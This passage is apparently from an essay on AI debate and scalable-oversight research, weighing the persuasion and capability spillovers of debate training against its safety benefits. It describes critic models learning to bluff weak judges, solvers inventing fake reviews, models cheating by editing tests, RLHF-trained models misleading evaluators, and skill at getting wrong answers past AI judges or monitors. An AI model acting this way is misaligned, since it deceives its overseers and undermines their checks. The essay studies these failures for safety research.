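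One of the methods was similar to the selection that Khan and colleagues used. A second model, trained on earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, chose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. An eight-billion-parameter model using this method moved people's opinions by about 9 points instead of 6, roughly as much as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained about 0.6 points. Training open models to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect.

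A model's ordinary training made a larger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were apparently the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points. They could not see what OpenAI had changed between the versions, so the gain can't be attributed to any particular method, but it shows that a company can make a model considerably more persuasive while improving it for general use.

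Greater persuasiveness came with more mistakes. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 12.5 percentage points less often than the older version's, and choosing the most persuasive replies lowered the accuracy of open models by 2.2 points. The mistakes did not seem to be the cause of the persuasiveness. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. Models were persuasive when they offered many facts, and a model that offers more facts may get more of them wrong.

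Arnesen and colleagues' debater won by presenting more evidence, which also persuaded people in one-sided political conversations. In the debates, a tool confirmed that the quotations were real. A model that did the same in a conversation without such a tool might cite more facts and get more of them wrong. Nobody has tested this, but it is one way a truth-seeking habit from debate could become a persuasive habit elsewhere.

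In a smaller experiment, the gain in persuasiveness depended on the training method. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, asked 835 Americans to read texts on ten political questions. They had first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing to write persuasive text. Training this model further on examples of persuasive arguments increased the average change of opinion from 0.103 to 0.178 on their scale, an effect of 0.30 standard deviations. Then training it to prefer the more successful of two arguments added only 0.03 standard deviations, which was not significant.

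This seems to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that imitation had little effect and selection had more. However, the methods differed somewhat. Dalmiere and colleagues used fixed texts instead of conversations and drew both kinds of training data from the same collection, so the model may have had little left to learn from the preference step. In both experiments, neither of which used debate, training aimed at persuasion had a measurable effect on people, but the results differ on which kind of training caused it.

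Whether greater persuasiveness is harmful depends partly on what the model argues for. According to *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet influenced people taking an online quiz more than did human persuaders who had an incentive to succeed. It raised the quiz takers' accuracy when it argued for right answers and lowered it when it argued for wrong ones. Its influence faded over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders' influence did not.

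People's impressions are a poor guide to the quality of an argument. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) generated 192 debates between people and language models on a British political topic. Readers ranked the models as the most persuasive, but the models scored much lower under a formal system that worked out whose arguments survived the other side's attacks, and people remained competitive. A judge who rewards the more persuasive speaker may therefore not be rewarding the better argument.

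### What shared weights may keep

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the solver and the critic shared one set of weights. A developer can stop asking for critiques once training ends, but this does not undo how training the critic changed those weights.

The critic also got a lot of practice arguing against correct solutions. About half of each training batch went to the critic, and about three-quarters of the solutions were correct once accuracy levelled off. From then on, roughly three-eighths of the training attempts rewarded the model for any votes it could win against a correct solution. Some of these attempts may have taught it nothing, since a judge who rejects every criticism of a correct solution gives the model no reason to prefer one criticism to another. But critics that faced a weaker judge did learn to bluff.

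The claim that debate training makes the finished model more persuasive is an inference, and Kenton and colleagues leave effects on persuasion to future work. The model might use its combative habits only in the critic's role. Habits that sway Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an argument about algebra might also have no effect on people. But even if the habits don't appear in ordinary answers, a user could ask the model to make the strongest case for a false claim, and it might do this better than it would have without debate training.

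An experiment could check this by training four copies of the same model on the same problems. The first would learn from an answer key, the second from a judge alone, the third from debate between a solver and critic that share weights, and the fourth from debate against a critic with its own weights. Each copy would then argue alone for assigned answers, half of them false, before people and judge models not used in the training. If sharing weights is a problem, the third copy should win more support for false answers than the fourth. Researchers would need to compare versions that solve problems equally well, because a model that understands a subject better may also argue about it better.

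They should also ask each copy ordinary questions, with no instruction to persuade, and count how often people accept its wrong answers. This would distinguish a model that can mislead on request from one that misleads by default.

The experiment is practical if the effect is large. It would need about 175 people per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, the size that Dalmiere and colleagues found. Detecting a difference a third as large would require nearly 1,600 per copy, so a small study that found no difference would not rule one out.

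### Separate weights and tighter limits

The most direct remedy is to give the critic its own weights and delete them after training, though this takes more memory. The solver would still get some practice at persuasion, because it earns its reward by convincing a judge. In versions where the solver answers the critic's objections, it also learns to win arguments. Designers could have a separate model write these replies too, or leave them out.

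Leaving out later rebuttals may do little harm. Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benefit to the judge came from the critic's opening statement, and that the rebuttals after it neither improved nor worsened the verdict. This matches Arnesen and colleagues' result for one-round debates. However, both tests used tasks with clear right answers, and Kenton and colleagues found that a reply helped when the judge was weak.

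Limiting how much the critic can write, which Kenton and colleagues had to do anyway, is even easier. But a word limit mainly protects the judge's verdict, and a critic restricted to 150 words can still learn which words are most persuasive.

A better judge would remove more of the incentive. Zhou found that a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers, apparently because the proposed answer influenced its calculation. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2%. When this kind of judge was used in training, its acceptance of wrong answers stayed at zero. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it has independently made the same mistake, so it can't be fooled more often than it gets the problem wrong. This is a strong guarantee for a judge that solves 93% of problems, as Zhou's did. But debate is meant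 for tasks that the judge can't solve, and a judge that solves only 30% of problems could still accept up to 70% of wrong answers.

### Ordinary training also rewards persuasion

Debate's supporters can point out that the usual alternative, training on human approval, has the same flaw and no opponent to correct it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that this kind of training tends to make models persuade evaluators even when the models are wrong. For comparison, the researchers rewarded the same kind of model only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. The model was correct more often, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because this training did not reward convincing explanations.

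The persuasion externality of debate is therefore the difference in persuasiveness between a model trained by debate and one trained on a judge's approval alone. Debate could make the solver less persuasive. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the solver trained against a critic did not learn to insert fake reviews, as the solver trained without one did, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. But the same model is also trained as the critic, and no experiment has yet measured whether the finished model is more or less persuasive as a result.

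## Weighing capability gains against safety gains

Hendrycks and Mazeika advised researchers to measure safety and capability separately. Two years later, they helped apply this advice to safety tests in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked whether the models that do well on these tests are simply the more capable ones. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

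### How oversight tests relate to capability

Ren and colleagues gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in areas such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. To get one capability score per model, they put the tests on a common scale and took the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models in the study, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

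They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. The measure was Spearman's correlation, which for n models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models finish in the same order on both lists, except that the second and third change places. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 90%.

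Two of the tests came from oversight research. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. QuALITY contains questions about long passages, and Khan et al. and Arnesen et al. used its stories in the debates they ran. Judged by their correlation with capability, both are also capability tests. The correlation was 77.7% for GPQA and 88.8% for QuALITY, compared with an average of 67.5% between two ordinary capability tests.

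Some other safety tests gave very different results. On a test of sycophancy, or repeating whatever answer the user seems to prefer, the correlation with capability was −66.8%, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. Lower sycophancy therefore could not have come merely from building a more capable model.

Ren and colleagues also set out an argument that scalable oversight is "late-stage capabilities" work. Once people can no longer judge a model's answers, developers will need better feedback than people can give, and oversight researchers are trying to provide it. On this view, those researchers are working on a capability problem that is not yet urgent.

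The paper lists this among the "dubious intuitive arguments" for and against each field, alongside the opposite claim that nobody could supervise a superhuman system without scalable oversight. Ren and colleagues wanted to replace both arguments with measurements. But they concluded from their measurements that many oversight methods "tend to be repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement", which is similar to the first argument.

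### What the correlations cannot show

That conclusion doesn't follow from the correlations, because they compare different models on the same test, while an oversight method changes how someone supervises a model. Khan and colleagues, for example, tested how well debate informs a judge who has not read the story. They needed questions that a capable model could answer from the story but the judge could not answer without it. Scores on any dataset with that property will tend to correlate with capability.

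The correlation would also be the same whether or not a method worked. If debate training added ten points to every model's score, the models would still rank in the same order.

Ren and colleagues themselves give an example of a measure that works differently within a model and between models. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Suppose a model answers questions with two options, is right 60% of the time and always claims to be 90% sure. Its score is

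0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.33.

If an overconfident model that is right 60% of the time learns to report 60% confidence, its Brier score improves to 0.24 (lower is better) with no change in accuracy. A more capable model that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence scores 0.09. When researchers compare many models, the Brier score mostly reflects accuracy, and Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between them. They accept that the score may still isolate calibration when researchers compare training techniques on a single model.

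Their criticism is fairer when applied to how researchers report results. A debate paper that reports only higher accuracy gives no reason to think the model has become safer in any other way. Kenton and colleagues give somewhat more reason, since they also showed that the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for longer and that the solver stopped inventing reviews.

### A comparison at equal cost

An experiment could measure how debate training affects honesty, persuasion and general skill compared with ordinary training that uses the same total amount of computing. Researchers would train ten copies of one model, five with a judge alone and five with a judge and a critic. Five runs of each kind would show how much the results vary by chance. Both groups would work on the same tasks. The computing total would include what the judge and critic use, so the judge-alone runs could give the solver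 many more attempts. The researchers would save a copy of each model at regular intervals.

General skill is the easiest of the three to measure. The researchers could use tests with answer keys on subjects that were not part of the training. They could test persuasion as in the experiment on shared weights described earlier.

Honesty is harder to measure because it is easy to confuse with accuracy. A model is honest if it states what it believes, even when that belief is wrong. The researchers could find out what a model believes by asking the same question repeatedly in different words, as Carro and colleagues did. They could then ask again while hinting that they would prefer a different answer, and see whether the model changed its answer. They could also give it programming tasks on which it can cheat by editing the tests, then ask whether it had cheated.

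The researchers can use the saved copies to compare models of equal skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge-alone models score 70% on the general tests and admit to 40% of their shortcuts, while the debate models finish at 74% and admit to 50%. Perhaps more skilled models are just more honest, in which case any other way of adding four points of skill would have had the same effect. To check, the researchers would test copies of the debate models saved when they scored 70%. If those copies admitted to 48% of their shortcuts, most of the improvement came from debate itself, but if they admitted to only 41%, most of it came with the extra skill.

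When the judge works alone, accuracy can peak and then fall, so the researchers should report results for both the best and the last checkpoint from each run.

A small version would be affordable. Ten runs as short as those of Wells and colleagues would cost about $2,500, plus the cost of recruiting people for the persuasion test. The results would be weak evidence about much larger models, but they could reveal a bad tradeoff early, for example if debate made the models more skilled and persuasive but no more honest.

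### Gains that companies would pursue anyway

Even a carefully measured capability gain might have happened without the research. In 2026, a researcher who builds training data to make models better at philosophy argued that gains in generic skills are not a large worry, because AI companies already train those skills directly and spend far more money on them. A more serious worry is a skill that would help an AI system escape human control but no company is trying to teach, such as finding flaws in the safeguards meant to contain it. A small research group could make a large difference to such a skill because nobody else is working on it.

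Safety researchers say that they can easily improve the skills they care about, and that companies have already made all the easy gains in capability. A critic of this kind of work argued that these claims contradict each other if the two sets of skills overlap.

The researcher replied with the example of Ainu, an indigenous language of northern Japan with very few living speakers. One of those speakers could probably make language models much better at Ainu, because hardly anyone has tried. The models could then debate ethics in Ainu, using what they had already learned in English, but they would be no better at ethics. So a neglected skill can be easy to improve even when it depends on general skills that are hard to improve.

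The same test gives different answers for the different spillovers from debate and amplification research.

| Spillover | Who else is pursuing it | Difference oversight research probably makes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in mathematics and code | Major developers, using answer keys | Almost none |
| Self-improvement loops with a checker | Groups that found them independently | Small |
| Scaffolds that split up tasks | Start-ups, academics and hobbyists | Slightly earlier tools |
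| A reliable reward for fuzzy tasks | Many developers, with limited success | Uncertain, possibly large |
| Winning over a judge when wrong | Few developers on purpose | Large relative to the effort |

Researchers disagree about whether others would develop debate as a reward for fuzzy tasks. One safety researcher guessed that capabilities researchers would notice and adopt debate if it improved the average quality of feedback, so safety researchers should not prioritize speeding it up. A researcher working on debate was willing to bet weakly against this. Debate has many fiddly design choices, and testing them is expensive because several models have to learn at once.

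The experiments give some support to each side. Kenton and colleagues had to balance their game by hand, and someone who tried the obvious version first might have given up. But Wells and colleagues' cheap experiment shows that many groups can afford to try, and Wu et al. trained a critic mainly to get better results. A delay of months or a few years seems more likely than a delay of a few weeks or a permanent one.

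Ordinary training can also make models more persuasive, so persuasion is less neglected than it may appear. But debate can also teach a model which mistakes an AI judge overlooks and how to get a wrong answer past it. Evading an AI monitor would take a similar skill, and companies have little commercial reason to teach it. If the 2026 argument is right, this skill deserves more attention than a two-point gain in math accuracy.

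If a company would have made the same improvement a month later, the safety researchers who made it first did little harm but also little good, and could have spent the time on something else. The researcher who made this argument considers the opportunity cost a much better reason than the externality for leaving generic skills to companies.

### Shared bottlenecks

The critic's main objection was that the same weaknesses hold back both alignment research and AI research in general. Current models judge evidence poorly, struggle with messy conceptual questions and become unreliable when there is no correct answer to check against. Debate is meant to fix the last of these. A model that learned to recognise a good research plan could use this skill to design either a test for deception or a more powerful kind of neural network.

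Faster progress would also leave less time for work that AI cannot speed up much. The critic's examples include campaigning for a pause in AI development, raising money for a new alignment technique and building technology to verify how much computing power others are using. A political campaigner with access to AI models from six months in the future would probably not get a law passed much sooner, but an AI laboratory would find those models very helpful.

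The critic also pointed out that a narrow method can have broad effects. Researchers discovered that models do better on hard questions when prompted to think step by step. This seemingly minor trick encouraged developers to train models to reason at length.

The researcher who favours improving models at philosophy replied that training on one kind of task usually does not carry over very far, though step-by-step reasoning was an exception. The researcher added that developers can train models for much of AI research using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because they can measure whether a new design scores higher, and that training with an AI judge is a weaker method that adds most in subjects like philosophy, where RLVR does not work. The researcher also said that someone who worries about spreading a powerful technique can contribute data instead, such as recordings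 of philosophers' conversations.

These replies apply better to a philosophy dataset than to debate, because debate is a technique, and the same researcher grants that techniques carry over from one subject to another by default. Parts of AI research are also fuzzy. A developer can measure how well a finished model performs but can't afford thousands of large training runs to find out which research ideas were worth pursuing, so a good judge of ideas would be valuable.

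Debate may make models more trustworthy, which is an advantage over work that only makes them better at alignment research. One critic thinks lack of trust is the main obstacle to handing this research over to AI systems, since models flatter users and are sometimes dishonest. Debate is supposed to stop training from rewarding these behaviors. If it succeeds, it will remove an obstacle that matters more for safety than for most commercial uses, though companies want trustworthy products too.

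### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how much the answer depends on what others would have done. Let G be the size of the gain in points on some test, p the chance that others would find the same method, and d the number of months they would take. Assume that the method is obsolete after 60 months in any case. The expected head start is then

p × d + (1 − p) × 60 months,

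and multiplying it by G gives the total effect in point-months. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Spillover | Gain G | Chance others find it, p | Delay d | Expected head start | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A useful scaffold | 20 points | 99% | 2 months | 2.6 months | 52 |
| A reward for fuzzy tasks | 10 points | 80% | 9 months | 19.2 months | 192 |
| Skill at misleading a judge | 5 points | 30% | 12 months | 45.6 months | 228 |

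The scaffold brings the largest gain but has the smallest effect, because somebody else would have built it within weeks. Skill at misleading a judge has the largest effect, although its gain is only five points. The order reverses if we ignore what others would have done, with 1,200 point-months for the scaffold and 300 for skill at misleading a judge.

These totals measure differences in capability, not how harmful each point is. Five points of skill at deceiving a monitor may be much worse than 20 points of skill at summarising documents. The totals also depend heavily on the chance that nobody else finds the method. Lowering p for the fuzzy-task reward from 80% to 60% raises the expected head start from 19.2 months to 29.4, while lengthening the delay from nine months to 12 raises it only to 21.6.

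Redundancy reduces the safety gains by the same proportion as the capability gains, so it makes the decision less important but can't turn a bad trade into a good one.

The balance changes if others would copy only part of the method. A company might adopt critics within nine months because they improve accuracy, but never give the critic separate weights or check whether the model has learned subtle ways of cheating. Safety researchers who developed those precautions would have up to 60 months of effect on safety and very little effect on capability. The researcher who doubted that debate needed speeding up made a similar distinction, and wanted to see work on whether debate prevents cheating that ordinary tests of feedback quality miss.

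### Whether early gains grow

The calculation counts a one-month speedup as one month, no matter when it happens. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 online post, argues that this underestimates early gains because progress compounds. A small improvement today helps researchers make the next one, so AI could become dangerous much sooner than the original improvement alone suggests. The post responds to Christiano, who had argued that safety research contributes a small part of total capability progress, and that others would increasingly have developed the same methods anyway.

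A commenter replied that compounding makes no difference if capability C grows exponentially, so that dC/dt = kC. Suppose a discovery advances the field by one month. The field then reaches every later level of capability one month earlier than it otherwise would have. The gap in capability keeps growing, but the gap in time stays at one month.

The post's argument works better if growth is faster than exponential, for example because AI systems increasingly do the research. Suppose dC/dt = kC², so that capability grows without limit as it approaches some date T. If nothing else changes, a 1% increase in capability then removes about 1% of the time left before T. That is more than a month with ten years left, but less than four days with one year left, so the same percentage gain would have removed far more time in 2018 than it would close to T. But a gain that puts the field one month ahead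 still brings T forward by only one month. The effect of an early discovery on T therefore depends on how long everyone else would have taken to make the same amount of progress.

An early success can also attract money, which these equations leave out. In the discussion below the post, its author gave the example of a discovery that brings in an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20% a year. After ten years it would be worth about $12.4 billion. This seems a more realistic way for a small technical advance to have large effects. It probably applies more to a popular product than to a debate experiment on competition mathematics. A laboratory can also reduce the risk by doing research on a new system without publicising it.

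*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* also warns that small contributions add up if every safety researcher assumes theirs will not matter. This is a reason to estimate the effect of the whole field.

### What caution costs

One alignment researcher made such an estimate with three quantities. A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. B is how much a safety researcher who ignores externalities speeds up capabilities, compared with someone working on capabilities directly. C is how much worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. Over a month in which the safety field makes one month of progress, it also speeds up capabilities by A × B months. The harm as a share of the benefit is therefore

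A × B × C.

The researcher guessed 1% to 10% for A, 10% for B and 10 for C, so the harm would be 1% to 10% of the benefit. At the low end, a month of work by the whole safety field would make AI arrive about 45 minutes sooner. The researcher put the harm closer to 1% after other adjustments, such as accounting for the large share of progress that comes from better chips and more investment.

B is the most disputed of these numbers. Many people in the safety community seem to think it is about 100%, and some put it as high as 1,000% for good alignment work because they believe safety researchers have unusually original ideas. At 1,000%, the harm would equal or exceed the benefit. The average B may also be wrong for debate. Someone who gets debate to work on fuzzy tasks would solve a problem that companies badly want solved, so their B could easily be near 100%. The harm would then be at least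 a tenth of the benefit, unless the work also did more than average for safety.

Avoiding externalities also has downsides. The same researcher estimated that giving up 30% of safety topics would do two to four times as much damage as losing 30% of the field's output, partly because people would crowd into the remaining topics.

How people compare projects also matters. Suppose one project produces one unit of safety progress and no capability progress, while another produces ten units of safety and one of capability. The first has an infinitely better ratio of safety to capability, but the second is better on safety minus harm as long as a unit of capability does less damage than nine units of safety can repair. Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to improve the balance between safety and capability can favour the first project, even though it produces much less safety progress.

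Some researchers have regretted being too careful about sharing their work. The online post *I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes one whose group avoided discussing its work even with other alignment researchers, for fear that its way of thinking would spread to OpenAI and speed up capabilities there. The researcher later thought that the group had too little evidence for this fear and "should have shared more".

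### Should safety researchers work on debate?

People oppose work on debate for several reasons. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue mainly for a division of labour in which companies pursue accuracy and safety researchers concentrate on properties, such as honesty, that can improve without gains in accuracy. By this standard, debate would be worth pursuing if it made models more honest at a given level of skill, which the equal-cost experiment could test.

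*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* objects to the goal of oversight research, which people often justify with the example of an AI system that runs a company and makes decisions no human can evaluate. The post argues that nobody should build such a system, and that developers should first get AI to safely do simpler things that people can judge for themselves. If they did, better feedback for superhuman tasks would look "mostly like capabilities research".

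The post also cautions against relying on the claim that someone else will do the research anyway. The claim may be true for years and then suddenly become false, for instance when a field is close to agreeing that a certain kind of system is too dangerous to build. One group's decision to continue could then do a lot to undermine the agreement.

In reply to the post, one reader argued that the danger comes from building systems clever enough to run a company, whatever jobs people give them. If developers keep making models more intelligent but can train them only on results they can measure, they will get very capable systems that are good at manipulating those measurements. The reader therefore preferred to limit the size of models and keep looking for better ways to supervise existing ones. Another reader disagreed, arguing that companies will make superhuman feedback a priority as soon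 as it is practical, and suggested that safety researchers work only on feedback about human values, such as whether an action is good for people's wellbeing.

The post does leave a role for AI-assisted judgement as an extra safety check. A developer could release a system only if people working alone and people with AI help both concluded that it was safe. The assistance would then help block systems without having to supply a reward for training more capable ones.

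Rohin Shah, who has worked on alignment at DeepMind, defends debate mainly as a way to provide a reward that a model cannot hack. He hopes it will make reward hacking less likely, and probably also scheming, in which a model pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own aims. People could also use the trained debaters to examine a suspicious action by a deployed system.

Another safety researcher in the same discussion thought the most important benefit of fixing flawed rewards was instead that models would be more useful. If a flawed reward were going to cause a catastrophe, this researcher expected earlier models to have exploited it in smaller ways that people would notice. Shah was less worried about this danger than about scheming, but did not dismiss it. He also thought that more useful models could improve safety, because better rewards could let a smaller model do a job that would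 otherwise need a larger one, and he thought the smaller model would be less likely to scheme. This helps only if developers use smaller models, and companies may prefer to apply the better rewards to the largest model they can build.

The harshest critics think that debate research could be harmful even if it had no effect on capabilities. One of them expects debate to fix visible problems, such as misleading answers, without changing a model's underlying goals. Developers would then overestimate how safe their systems were and keep building more powerful ones. This critic gave about a 25% chance that there is a low-risk way to solve alignment with AI assistants without a large slowdown, and at most a 10% chance that people would find it and use it in practice. The critic calls these numbers guesses, but giving two estimates separates how well a method could work from how well a hurried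 company would use it.

A supporter replied that debate only has to work for the first AI system that can solve alignment for its successor, not for arbitrarily powerful systems. Researchers can then rely on that first system's solution. The critic accepted that this would be enough, but said nobody could tell in advance whether debate would keep working until then. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* raises a related problem. If people trust a new system because a trusted assistant helped check it, they still need some other reason to trust the first assistant.

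The critic would welcome a different kind of debate research, which studies how and when the method fails and how to predict those failures. The critic would not count higher test scores as progress, because there will be plenty of debate methods but few good arguments for when they are safe to use. Some existing experiments already do part of this work. Kenton and colleagues deliberately weakened their judge and saw the critic model learn to bluff, and Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which a critic model stops helping. Competitors can get some practical hints from such research, but it is mainly useful for helping developers learn when not to trust the method.
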